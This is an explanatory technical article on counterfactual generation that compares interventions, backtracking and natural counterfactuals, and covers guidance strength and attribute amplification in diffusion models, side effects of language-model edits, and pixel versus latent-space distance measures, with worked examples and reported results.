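The raise brings $3,000 of extra savings, which is a legitimate downstream change. It follows from the intervention through an equation that the intervention did not change, with the applicant's own u still at 2,500. A penalty on total difference would discourage the extra savings, just as it would favour the broken wire in Fine's story about Nixon.

Someone who knows the equations can check whether a change is legitimate by recovering the noise from the counterfactual. A salary of $85,000 with savings of $28,000 gives u = 2,500, as before. At the same salary, savings of $35,000 would give u = 9,500, so something other than the raise must have changed.

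Many observed variables can change while their own noise terms stay fixed. In *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, de Aguas and Jullum (2026) fitted a causal model to census data in which education affects working hours and occupation. For people whom a classifier had predicted to earn $50,000 or less, they asked what would have been different had the prediction been the opposite, allowing only the noise in education to change. In the version that resampled this noise, education was higher with an average probability of 99.6%. Working hours were also higher with a probability of 76.6%, and occupation was different with a probability of 63.3%, although the noise terms of both were unchanged.

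### Keeping the laws and changing the noise

The plan to add $5,000 to savings does not specify where the money would come from. An intervention treats it as coming from outside the model. If the savings had grown in the usual way, the applicant would have had a higher salary or a larger u.

In a structural causal model, an outcome can differ only if an equation or the noise changes. An intervention overrides an equation. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops the alternative, which keeps every equation and traces the difference back to the noise.

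A firing squad example shows the difference between intervening and backtracking. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. If an intervention keeps A from shooting, because A disobeys or the rifle jams, B still shoots and the prisoner still dies. Backtracking keeps the rule that A shoots whenever the captain signals, so if A did not shoot, the captain did not signal and the court did not order the execution. B therefore does not shoot either, and the prisoner lives. The intervention changes one event but breaks one rule, while backtracking changes all five events and breaks no rules.

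Backtracking also keeps a change small, in this case the change in noise. For observed noise u, it gives each alternative u′ a weight, for example one proportional to exp(−d(u′, u)), so that closer alternatives count more. It then discards every alternative that fails to produce the supposed event and solves the unchanged equations with the rest. Sometimes no alternative remains. For example, no setting of the noise makes the captain signal without A shooting.

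Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, apply the idea to images. One version of their method returns only the most likely answer, which it finds by solving

min over u′: Σ dᵢ(uᵢ′, uᵢ), subject to the equations giving the supposed value.

They usually use squared distance for d, which tends to spread the change over several noise terms. A sparse variant limits how many noise terms change, so the choice between making few changes and making small ones also applies to noise terms.

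A test of the method used handwritten digits in which thicker strokes also tend to be brighter, because thickness is a cause of brightness in the data. When a digit's brightness was raised, backtracking made its strokes thicker as well. An intervention left the thickness alone and produced bright, thin digits, which are rare in the data. The two methods agreed when the thickness was changed instead. Thickness has no causes in this model apart from its own noise, so backtracking had nothing further upstream to change.

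### Backtracking only as far as needed

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. One could intervene to keep Tom on his feet despite the braking, but that may be physically impossible and is unlikely to appear in the data. It is more natural to suppose that the bus slowed down gradually.

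Their method first considers the plain intervention and changes earlier causes only if the result would be too unusual. Let v be the observed values of the target variable and everything upstream of it, and v′ their counterfactual values. The version they use in their main experiments solves

min over v′: Σ |vⱼ′ − vⱼ|

subject to the target having its supposed value and ε < F(vⱼ′ | causes of j) < 1 − ε for every j.

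F is the proportion of cases with the same causes in which variable j is at or below vⱼ′. With ε = 0.0001, a value counts as natural unless it lies in the lowest or highest 0.01% of those cases. The method rescales the variables to make their differences comparable. It then intervenes on the target and on any causes that had to change, and computes everything downstream with the original noise. If intervening on the target alone passes the test, the answer is the same as Pearl's.

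Hao and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they could check the predictions of a model learned from the data against the true equations. In one simulation, variable 1 affects variable 2, and both affect variable 3. When they changed variable 2, the average error in the predicted value of variable 3 was 0.297 with plain interventions and 0.114 with natural counterfactuals. Natural counterfactuals also reduced the error when they changed variable 1, from 0.382 to 0.354. This second improvement arose because the method leaves out cases for which it finds no natural answer, not because of backtracking, since variable 1 has no causes.

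They also changed the brightness of 10,000 digits, on a scale from 64 to 255, and measured how far each generated image's brightness was from the requested value. This table gives the results with ε = 0.001.

| Type of case | Number | Error, intervention | Error, natural counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervention already natural | 5,865 | 3.97 | 4.01 |
| Natural only after backtracking | 3,159 | 8.95 | 4.49 |
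| No natural answer found | 975 | 14.3 | 14.1 |

All of the improvement came from the cases where backtracking made a difference. The improvement was also larger when the causes constrained their effects more tightly. In computer-generated pictures of a teapot, the error in the teapot's depth fell from 0.100 to 0.058 when the variables were strongly related, but only from 0.025 to 0.024 when they were weakly related.

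These errors measure how far each image is from its own method's target values, and the two methods have different targets. In one example, the task was to reduce a digit's brightness from 252 to 82. The digit had a stroke thickness of 4.7. The intervention kept 4.7 as its target thickness, and the resulting image measured 2.6. The natural method had a target of 1.4, and its image measured 1.8. The natural method came closer to its target, but its image was further from the original digit. The experiment shows that image generators are better at producing common combinations of features, not that the digit would have had thinner strokes if it had been dimmer.

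### One model, three answers

The differences are easiest to see in a small model that von Kügelgen and colleagues use:

X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = X + Y + U_Z.

Each noise term follows a standard normal distribution, so it averages zero and lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. What would X and Z have been if Y had been 3?

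An intervention sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking requires U_X + U_Y = 3. If it penalises changes in both terms equally, by squared distance, the best solution raises each to 1.5, which gives X = 1.5 and Z = 3.5. The natural method checks whether Y = 3 is too unusual when X = 1. This value of Y requires U_Y = 2, which is well within the limits of about ±3.72 set by ε = 0.0001, so the natural method gives the same answer as the intervention.

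The three methods all give different results for the counterfactual in which Y is 6. With X still at 1, U_Y would have to be 5, a value that a standard normal variable exceeds less than once in three million draws. The natural method therefore raises X just enough to bring U_Y down to 3.72. The last row of the table shows the result of minimizing only the total difference in observed values.

| Method | X and Z if Y had been 3 | X and Z if Y had been 6 |
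|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 1 and 3 | 1 and 6 |
| Natural counterfactual, ε = 0.0001 | 1 and 3 | 2.28 and 7.28 |
| Backtracking, equal weights | 1.5 and 3.5 | 3 and 8 |
| Smallest total difference | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

The last row keeps Z at 2 even though Y is one of its causes. With Y at 6, the equation for Z would hold only if U_Z happened to fall from −1 to −5, which would cancel the effect of the change in Y. None of the three causal methods allows this.

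Two of the methods also depend on settings that the data do not determine. If backtracking treats U_Y as almost fixed, nearly all of the change falls on X, and the answer for Y = 3 approaches X = 2 and Z = 4. If it treats U_X as almost fixed, the answer approaches the one the intervention gives. For the natural method, raising ε to 0.001 changes the answer for Y = 6 to X = 2.91 and Z = 7.91, and at ε = 0.01 there is no answer. Hao and colleagues saw the same trade-off with digits, where raising ε from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the number of cases without a natural answer from 794 to 1,166 in 10,000.

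### Choosing between the methods

Von Kügelgen and colleagues would keep interventions for people deciding what to do, because a loan applicant who raises their income needs to know what will follow. They recommend backtracking for diagnosis, where the question is how a different outcome would have come about. People seem to make a similar distinction. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gerstenberg and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of the supposed event, and that most did not when asked about its effects.

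The main argument for backtracking over intervention is that it stays closer to what the data can support. It leaves every equation unchanged and requires knowing only how the noise determines the observed values, not which variable affects which. Ignoring causal direction is also its main weakness, because it means backtracking cannot show what would happen if someone changed a variable. Suppose X and Y are always equal. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or both may equal the same noise variable. Backtracking gives the same answers in all three cases, whereas an intervention on X changes Y only in the first.

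Hao and colleagues object to interventions on practical grounds. Plain interventions often apply a learned model to situations unlike any in its training data, where its outputs are unreliable. Hao and colleagues consider it "epistemologically and ethically dubious" to act on such outputs, but they concede that interventions, when correctly inferred, are better at revealing causal relations and the effects of particular actions.

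Hao and colleagues also object to backtracking for several reasons. Noise is unobserved, so different models of the same data can give different distances, and a small change in noise may produce a large change in what people can see. Backtracking can also make unnecessary changes, since a method that samples the noise may return a case that differs from the observed one even when the supposition is already true. This last objection does not apply to the version by Kladny and colleagues that returns only the most likely answer, because the noise closest to the original is then the original itself. Hao and colleagues did not compare their method with backtracking in experiments because they were unsure whether backtracking could work in practice.

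De Aguas and Jullum also think that full backtracking allows too much to change. They let the modeller choose which noise terms may differ and hold the others fixed. In the small model, if only U_Y may change, the answer for Y = 3 is the same as under the intervention. If only U_X may change, X is 2 and Z is 4. If only U_Z may change, Y cannot be 3, because U_Z has no effect on Y. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) takes a similar approach without requiring a causal model. Whether it allows backtracking depends on which facts the modeller holds fixed.

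The choice of method matters less for the handwritten 3. In Sanchez and Tsaftaris's model, the digit's only cause is its own noise, so changing it to an 8 requires no other change upstream. If 8s are common enough to count as natural, all three methods keep the noise that produced the slant and stroke width. The choice matters more for brain scans if a model includes age as a cause of ventricle size. Intervening to enlarge the ventricles would leave the patient's age unchanged, while backtracking would usually make the patient older and alter the rest of the brain to match.

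## How strong interventions override the observed case

Choosing between intervening and backtracking determines which variables should change, but a generator still has to turn the new values into an image. Many image generators have a setting for how hard they push the image towards the target value, and an intervention is strong when this setting is high. A structural causal model has no such setting, because a hard intervention such as do(digit = 8) replaces the digit's equation with a constant. With the push set to zero, the generator may return the original 3, even though do(digit = 8) is still a hard intervention. With a very large push, it may return an unmistakable 8 in what looks like someone else's handwriting.

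### Steering an image with a classifier

Diff-SCM, the diffusion model of Sanchez and Tsaftaris, uses a network that estimates noise and a classifier that predicts the digit from a partly noised image. The classifier works against the causal direction, from image to digit, but its gradient can still be used to intervene on the digit by steering the image towards an 8.

Let x be the image at the current stage, ε the network's estimate of the noise in it, and α a number that falls from 1 for the clean image to almost 0 for pure static. Abduction starts from the observed 3 and repeats two calculations:

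clean guess = (x − √(1 − α) · ε) / √α

next x = √α′ · clean guess + √(1 − α′) · ε

α′ is the value of α at the next stage. The first line removes the estimated noise to approximate the clean image, and the second mixes that approximation with slightly more of the same noise. Neither step adds new randomness, and the static at the end is u.

The action step requires no work in this model, because the digit has no causes from which to cut it off. Prediction then starts from u and uses the same two lines to move back towards a clean image, with a little less noise each time. Before each step, it replaces ε with

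ε − s · √(1 − α) · ∇ log p(8 | x),

where ∇ log p(8 | x) is the classifier's gradient and s is the guidance scale.

Suppose α = 0.64, one pixel has the value 0.7 and the estimated noise there is 0.5. Without guidance, the clean guess for that pixel is (0.7 − 0.6 · 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.5. If the gradient at the pixel is 0.2, guidance raises the guess to 0.56 at s = 0.7 and to 0.77 at s = 3. The increase is proportional to s, and guidance shifts the guess again at every step.

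Sanchez and Tsaftaris name three influences on the finished image: the recovered noise, the classifier and the noise-estimating network. Only the recovered noise contains information about the observed 3, and it enters once, as the starting point. The other two act at every step. The classifier's gradient pushes the image towards a more probable 8, whoever wrote the 3, and the noise-estimating network keeps the image looking like a real digit, but not necessarily one in the same handwriting. As s grows, the classifier's repeated pushes outweigh the differences between starting points, and 3s by different writers turn into similar 8s.

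The intervention needs some strength, because at s = 0 the model rebuilds the original 3. The noise-estimating network does not receive the digit as an input, so the exogenous noise it produces contains everything about the image, including that it shows a 3. Sanchez and Tsaftaris report that at s = 3, the largest value they tried, the images move to the target class regardless of the exogenous noise. They chose s = 0.7 after scoring the whole range with counterfactual latent divergence.

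The classifier's gradient can also be misleading. Suppose that one group of writers produces most of the 8s in a data set and also presses harder on the pen. A classifier trained on these images would associate thick strokes with 8s, so its gradient would thicken the strokes when changing a 3 into an 8. Sanchez and Tsaftaris acknowledge that a common cause of class and image would bias the gradient in this way. A larger s amplifies this bias along with the rest of the gradient.

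A search that penalises distance is less likely to lose the original, because the penalty applies for as long as the search runs. Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) use such a search on brain and lung scans in *ACAT*. They follow a classifier's gradient to move a scan's latent code towards the target class. They warn that this alone could compromise the image's individual characteristics, so they also penalise the distance between the new code and the original one. Diff-SCM has no such penalty.

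### What guidance does to a distribution

Many generators now do without a separate classifier. In classifier-free guidance, a single network learns to estimate noise both with and without a description c of the image, because training withholds the description at random. The sampler then combines the two estimates:

guided ε = (1 − ω) · (ε without c) + ω · (ε with c).

At ω = 1, only the estimate that uses the description counts. Above 1, the formula goes past that estimate, further away from the one that ignores the description. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, describe the effect as sampling in proportion to

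p(x) · p(c | x)^ω.

The first factor measures how common an image is, and the second measures how clearly it fits the description. Raising the second factor to a power above 1 favours images that fit the description unusually clearly. The scale s in Diff-SCM has the same role as ω.

The effect is easy to calculate when a single number takes the place of the image. Let x = m + u, where m is an attribute such as stroke thickness, measured so that its average is zero, and u is individual variation. Both follow a standard normal distribution. For a given m, x has mean m and variance 1. Across all cases, x has mean 0 and variance 2, and someone who knew only x would estimate m as x/2, with variance 1/2. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of p(x) · p(m | x)^ω is therefore

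−x²/4 − ω(m − x/2)²,

which describes a normal distribution with mean 2ωm/(1 + ω) and variance 2/(1 + ω).

For m = 1, the mean is 1.00 at ω = 1, 1.43 at ω = 2.5 and 1.67 at ω = 5, while the variance falls from 1 to 0.57 to 0.33. The higher means are exaggerated, since typical cases with m = 1 have an x of 1. This exaggeration affects attributes that should stay the same as well as the one that should change. If the description includes both the digit and the stroke thickness, ω strengthens both, so a request to change only the digit also makes thick strokes thicker. As the variance falls, cases with the same description become more alike.

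In practice, diffusion sampling only approximates this distribution, because the sampler applies the guidance formula separately at each noise level. The resulting distributions differ from those produced by adding noise to the guided distribution of clean values. At ω = 5 and α = 0.5, for instance, the formula gives a variance of 0.43, whereas adding noise would give 0.67.

In this example we can work out what the sampler does instead, assuming a perfect network and infinitely small steps. If the network receives the true value of m during noising, abduction recovers u exactly, as x − m. Guided denoising then returns

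new x = k · m + 2^((1 − ω)/2) · u,

where k is 1 at ω = 1, 1.84 at ω = 2.5 and 2.33 at ω = 5. The multiplier on u falls from 1 to 0.59 and then to 0.25. So the sampler exaggerates the attribute more than the formula suggests, and it removes more of the individual variation. The table follows two cases that both have m = 1, with no intervention at all.

| ω | Case with u = 1 | Case with u = −1 | Gap between them |
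|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.43 | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 2.08 | 0.50 |

Only the first row is correct, because neither case was supposed to change. At ω = 5, three-quarters of the difference between the two cases has disappeared, even though abduction was perfect.

### Attribute amplification

Xia and colleagues looked for the same exaggeration, which they call attribute amplification, in real images. Their remedy is to give different attributes different guidance weights. Their data sets included photographs of faces (CelebA-HQ) and chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR). They labelled the faces as smiling or not, male or not, and young or not. For the X-rays, they studied sex, race and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They treated the attributes they studied in each data set as independent, so changing one should leave the others alone.

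Separate classifiers scored the generated images. The score is the chance, in per cent, that a classifier ranks a random image meant to have the attribute above one meant to lack it, so guessing would score 50. When Xia and colleagues changed whether a face was young, the score for youth was only 62.3 at ω = 1 but 77.7 at ω = 3, which shows why people use stronger guidance.

Guidance raised the other scores too. When the edit changed whether a face was smiling, increasing ω from 1 to 3 raised the smiling score by 12.3 points and the youth score by 11.7. The higher youth score means that young faces looked more clearly young and older faces more clearly old, not that young faces became old. Part of the increase may have restored signs of age that the edit had blurred, because the youth score was 78.6 at ω = 1, while the same classifier scored 82.8 on real photographs. At ω = 3 the score was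 90.3, so the generated faces apparently showed their age more clearly than real ones do.

Factored classifier-free guidance divides the attributes into groups and gives each group its own weight:

guided ε = (ε without c) + Σ ω_g · [(ε with only group g) − (ε without c)].

Xia and colleagues mostly split the attributes into two groups. One contains the attributes that the intervention sets and everything downstream of them in the causal graph, and the other contains the attributes that should stay the same. The strong push therefore also applies to legitimate downstream changes. In the one-number example, an attribute in the second group with a weight of 1 would stay at m + u however hard the sampler pushed on the first group.

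The table compares ordinary guidance at ω = 3 with factored guidance, which used a weight of 3 for the affected group and 1.2 for the unchanged group. Each figure is the change in score relative to ω = 1.

| Intervention | Guidance | Target attribute | Attributes that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (faces) | Ordinary | +12.3 | Male +3.0, young +11.7 |
| Smiling (faces) | Factored | +13.1 | Male −1.5, young −1.0 |
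| Young (faces) | Ordinary | +15.4 | Smiling +11.0, male +4.2 |
| Young (faces) | Factored | +25.3 | Smiling −0.8, male −5.7 |
| Sex (X-rays) | Ordinary | +7.5 | Race +17.3, effusion +10.7 |
| Sex (X-rays) | Factored | +7.6 | Race −1.1, effusion +0.6 |
| Effusion (X-rays) | Ordinary | +17.8 | Sex +5.3, race +15.5 |
| Effusion (X-rays) | Factored | +18.8 | Sex +0.6, race +1.0 |

Xia and colleagues report an off-target change for do(sex) of +0.6 with factored guidance and +10.7 with ordinary guidance. In one table they describe these figures as averages over the attributes that should stay the same, but the full results show that they are for effusion alone. Race changed even more under ordinary guidance. A clinician comparing an X-ray with its counterfactual of the other sex would therefore see signs of disease, or of its absence, that the change of sex should not have produced.

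The same problem appeared in mammograms, where strong guidance towards a different breast density added circular skin markers. Two newer guidance rules, CFG++ and APG, also amplified attributes, and factoring reduced the effect in both.

Factored guidance can overcorrect. When Xia and colleagues used it to change whether a face was young, the score for "male" fell by 5.7 points. With a weight of 2.5 on youth and 1 on the other attributes, that score fell by 9.8 points, so they chose 1.2 instead of 1 to limit such losses. The method assumes that the attribute groups are independent given the noisy image, in which case a weight of 1 should be enough. But "male" and "young" have a correlation of −0.33 in these photographs, so a push towards youth may also be a push towards features more common in women. Factored guidance also gives the network partial descriptions, although in training it received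 either the whole description or none of it.

Factored guidance also preserves only some of the individual detail. Xia and colleagues tested reversibility, or how well undoing an intervention recovers the original image. After they changed a smile and changed it back, the average pixel error, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, was 0.113 at ω = 1 and 0.263 at ω = 3. Factored guidance lowered the error at ω = 3 to 0.177, removing a little over half of the increase.

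The method requires labels for the attributes and knowledge of which ones the intervention affects. Attributes that are hard to separate must share a group, so guidance strengthens them together. Xia and colleagues chose the weights by trial, and the two-group version runs the network three times per step instead of twice. Features without labels have no weight of their own, so whether they stay the same depends on how much of the recovered noise survives. In one example, strong ordinary guidance towards a smile also gave the person glasses, which were not among the three labelled attributes.

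### Choosing the guidance scale

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) measures the gain from stronger guidance. It adds a trainable module to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, without changing the generator's weights. The module supplies the values of causally related attributes, which for faces are age, gender, beard and baldness. The method uses guidance only in the prediction step, not during abduction.

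The experiment used five guidance scales and 400 photographs from CelebA, another collection of faces. The table gives the F1 score for each attribute when the intervention was on that attribute. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

| Guidance scale | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
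| 1 | 42.0 | 97.7 | 31.5 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 51.9 | 99.6 | 46.4 | 55.1 |
| 3 | 58.8 | 99.8 | 53.4 | 59.8 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 100 | 55.6 | 59.8 |
| 5 | 63.4 | 100 | 57.0 | 63.0 |

The score for age rose 16.8 points between scales 1 and 3, but only 4.6 between scales 3 and 5. Meanwhile, the images became less realistic as a set, and their counterfactual latent divergence worsened. The researchers chose a scale of 3 for these faces, 1.5 for a set of high-resolution faces, and no extra guidance for brain scans, so a scale that suits one data set may be too strong for another.

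Stronger guidance did not always improve the score. The scores in the table come from the full version of the method, whose training links each attribute to its own word in the generator's prompt and keeps those words distinct. In a plain version without these features, the score for age fell slightly, from 38.0 at scale 1 to 37.1 at scale 5. Guidance strengthens whatever the model associates with an attribute, so it helps little if the model has not learned to tell age apart from other things.

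The same experiment shows that scores for attributes that should stay the same are hard to interpret. When the intervention was on baldness, the F1 score for age rose from 73.6 at scale 1 to 91.4 at scale 5. Stronger guidance may have kept the edit from changing people's apparent age, or it may have exaggerated their age and made it easier to classify. The F1 score cannot distinguish these explanations because it only measures whether the classifier's labels are correct.

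### Side effects in language models

Researchers also intervene on language models, usually to change one fact or habit and leave everything else alone. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) tested whether these interventions are as narrow as intended by asking what a given text would have been if the altered model had written it. The interventions are soft, because they replace parts of the model's computation with other computations rather than constants, but they can still have wide effects.

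A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token and draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. Ravfogel and colleagues separate the scores from the randomness by adding an independent random number to each score and picking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly the same probability as in the original draw. These random numbers are the exogenous noise, and once they are fixed, the model's scores determine the text.

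Suppose "Paris" has a score of 2 and "Rome" a score of 0, and the random numbers added to them are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 0.9, so the model writes "Paris". If an edit changes the scores to 1 and 1.5, the same random numbers give totals of 1.1 and 2.4, and the model writes "Rome". If a weaker edit changes the scores to 1.5 and 0.5, the totals are 1.6 and 1.4, and the model still writes "Paris".

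Abduction infers the random numbers from the text. Many combinations would have produced the same tokens, so Ravfogel and colleagues draw one at random from those that fit. For each position, they draw the winning total, then draw lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtract the scores to recover the random numbers. With these numbers, the unaltered model would reproduce the original text, so any difference in the counterfactual comes from the intervention. As with y = 2x + u and its rival, the probabilities alone don't determine which mechanism is right. Ravfogel and colleagues defend theirs on the grounds that it is simple and has long been used in research on human choice.

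They applied the method to two models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, and to several kinds of intervention:

- A knowledge-editing method called MEMIT changed selected weights in GPT2-XL, either to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome or to move koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
- Steering shifted a model's internal activations as it wrote, to make it more truthful or to change how it represented gender.
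- Instruction tuning trained LLaMA3 further on examples of following instructions.

For each intervention, the original model continued 500 prompts by up to 25 tokens. The prompts were the first five words of randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, which are rarely related to the Louvre, koalas or the other targets, so a narrow intervention should have left nearly all of the text unchanged. The researchers measured the change by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, relative to length. MEMIT was the most precise method, but its two edits still produced distances of about 10–15%.

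Small changes grow because each token becomes part of the context for the next. Once a single word differs, the model computes new scores for every later token, and the recovered random numbers are applied to those scores instead. After instruction tuning, for example, a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about an Egyptian squash player.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at text about the edited fact. In one example, the original model wrote that Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and the edited model wrote that Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. They count such changes as a failure of minimality, caused either by the edit or by associations the model already had between cities and other facts. Some of the changes could also be legitimate consequences, since a pope might well have founded the Louvre if it had been in Rome. Edit distance cannot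 distinguish these consequences from unwanted changes, so the unrelated Wikipedia prompts are the cleaner test.

The edit also did not reliably change its target fact. For 75 sentences that originally placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The intervention was too weak on its target and too broad elsewhere, so changing its strength would not have solved both problems.

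## Measuring the difference: pixels and latent space

The edit distance that Ravfogel and colleagues used counts every changed token equally, regardless of how much it matters. Measures for numbers and images also require choosing which differences count and by how much.

### Distances on the raw data

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, divides minimality into sparsity, which is how few features change, and proximity, which is how close the counterfactual stays to the original. Researchers commonly use four measures:

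- the number of changed features
- the sum of the absolute changes
- the scaled sum that Wachter and colleagues recommend, with each change divided by the feature's typical spread
- Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes

Suppose a lender looks at income and savings, both in thousands of dollars, and at missed payments. The typical spreads of these three features are 20, 5 and 1. The table compares four edits that would each lead to approval, with the smallest value in each column in bold.

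| Edit | Features changed | Sum | Scaled sum | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +20 | **1** | 20 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| Income +10, savings +2 | 2 | 12 | **0.90** | 10.2 |
| Savings +5, missed payments −1 | 2 | **6** | 2.00 | 5.1 |
| Income +3, savings +3, missed payments −1 | 3 | 7 | 1.75 | **4.4** |

Each measure selects a different edit. The count is lowest for a single change, whatever its size. In the plain sum, one missed payment counts as much as $1,000. If the lender recorded money in dollars instead of thousands, missed payments would hardly affect the sum. Scaling removes this dependence on units. Euclidean distance favours several small changes over one large one because squaring gives large changes disproportionate weight.

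The sum of absolute changes also encourages sparsity. Each unit of change to a feature adds the same amount to the sum, so a search tends to leave a feature alone unless changing it is clearly worthwhile. With squared distance, a tiny first change adds almost nothing, so a search tends to alter many features slightly.

*FlowCF* (2026) reports sparsity and proximity separately and averages them only over explanations that changed the model's decision. Otherwise, a method could get a perfect score by changing nothing.

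People do not consistently prefer explanations that score well on these measures. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 85 explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease from 167 people, who judged qualities such as how plausible and satisfying each explanation was. Across all 85 explanations, the number of changed features and the sum of absolute changes each had a correlation with the combined rating smaller than 0.1 in absolute value. For mushrooms alone, both measures had moderate to strong negative correlations with some ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. The direction of this preference is uncertain, however, because the questionnaire coded the best answer as 1 and the worst as 4, and the paper does not mention reversing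 the scale. With only 25 to 30 explanations per data set, the study could reliably detect only large correlations. Participants also rated the quality of the explanations, not how similar the two cases seemed.

### Why pixels mislead

The raw features of an image are its pixels. Suppose an image shows a white vertical stroke on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, where white is 1 and black is 0. Moving the stroke one pixel to the side changes 40 pixels, so the absolute changes sum to 40 and the Euclidean distance is 6.3. Erasing it changes only 20 pixels, so the sum is 20 and the Euclidean distance is 4.5. By both measures, moving the stroke slightly is a larger change than removing it. The problem is less severe for thicker strokes. Moving a stroke three pixels wide by one pixel still changes 40 pixels, while erasing it changes 60.

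The same problem affected *MS-GS* (2025), a method for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs, because its rendered views were slightly misaligned with the real ones. A shift of a few pixels sharply lowered two standard measures: PSNR, which is based on squared pixel errors, and SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. DreamSim, a newer measure that combines several neural networks tuned to human judgements, barely changed with the shift but fell steadily as the researchers added more blur, which is a real loss of quality.

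Pixel distance can also favour the wrong counterfactual when an intervention changes an image's shape. Turning a 3 into an 8 requires closing two gaps on the left. If each gap needs a stroke eight pixels long and the 3 was written with a pen three pixels wide, closing both gaps at that width changes 48 pixels, while closing them with strokes one pixel wide changes only 16. The 8 with mismatched thin strokes is therefore closer to the original in pixel distance than the 8 whose new strokes match the original width.

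In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) had models reproduce photographs of faces without any intervention, once and then ten times in succession. A perfect model would have returned the original. They compared a variational autoencoder (VAE), a hierarchical VAE with several layers of latent codes, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. The table gives the sum of absolute pixel changes and LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on a neural network. Lower is better for both.

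| Model | Pixels, once | Pixels, ten times | LPIPS, once | LPIPS, ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 127.8 | 123.4 | 0.295 | 0.424 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 129.4 | 138.8 | 0.063 | 0.200 |
| GAN | 115.3 | 128.4 | 0.290 | 0.462 |

The researchers judged by eye that the hierarchical VAE preserved details, the plain VAE made the faces progressively blurrier, and the GAN altered both faces and backgrounds. The hierarchical VAE also scored best on LPIPS, but it scored worst on pixel distance. The plain VAE's pixel distance even improved slightly between the first and tenth rounds, although its images were getting blurrier. On handwritten digits, the two measures ranked the models in the same order, so pixel distance may be less misleading for simple images on plain backgrounds.

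Pixel comparison makes more sense when the true counterfactual is available, as it can be in simulated data. Researchers can then compare the generated image with the true counterfactual instead of the factual image, so every pixel should match. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) argues that squared pixel error should be the main measure in this case, because it covers both the intended change and the preservation of individual detail. A correct digit in slightly the wrong place would still score poorly.

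### Comparing latent codes

Sanchez and Tsaftaris compare images through a VAE, which they train to capture all the factors that vary in the data. For handwritten digits, the VAE replaces an image's 784 pixels with 20 latent coordinates. For each coordinate, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ, which expresses the encoder's uncertainty about the image's position.

They measure the difference between two images by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions. To compare image P with image Q, one draws points from P's distribution and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each point is under P than under Q. The result is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the Gaussian distributions of a VAE, which treats the coordinates as independent, it is

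D(P‖Q) = Σ [ln(σ_Q / σ_P) + (σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²) / (2σ_Q²) − ½],

where the sum is over the latent coordinates.

For one coordinate with means of 0 and 1 and both spreads equal to 0.5, the logarithm is zero, the fraction is 1.25 / 0.5 = 2.5, and the divergence is 2. If both spreads are 0.1 instead, the fraction is 1.01 / 0.02 = 50.5 and the divergence is 50. The gap between the means is the same, but the divergence is 25 times as large because the distributions now hardly overlap.

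When the spreads are equal, the formula for each coordinate reduces to the squared gap divided by 2σ². This is half the square of a scaled distance, with the encoder's uncertainty as the scale instead of the feature's spread in the data. Because the gap is squared, the divergence does not add up like an ordinary distance. With spreads of 0.5, the divergences from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are 2 each, for a total of 4, but the divergence from 0 to 2 is 8.

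The order of the images also matters. If the means are equal and the spreads are 0.5 for P and 1 for Q, the divergence is ln 2 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.32. Swapping P and Q gives −ln 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.81, because the wider distribution often produces points that are very improbable under the narrower one. Sanchez and Tsaftaris always put the factual image second, so every comparison with a given factual uses that image's spread as the divisor. Melistas and colleagues' formula puts the factual first when comparing it with real examples, so the divisor changes from one example to the next.

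A divergence of 2 or 50 is hard to interpret on its own, so counterfactual latent divergence ranks it among the divergences for real examples.

### Where latent distances go wrong

A change in a feature that the encoder ignores does not affect the divergence. Because VAE training rewards more than accurate reconstruction, the encoder may ignore a detail that covers only a few pixels, such as an earring. Removing the earring could then produce a divergence of zero.

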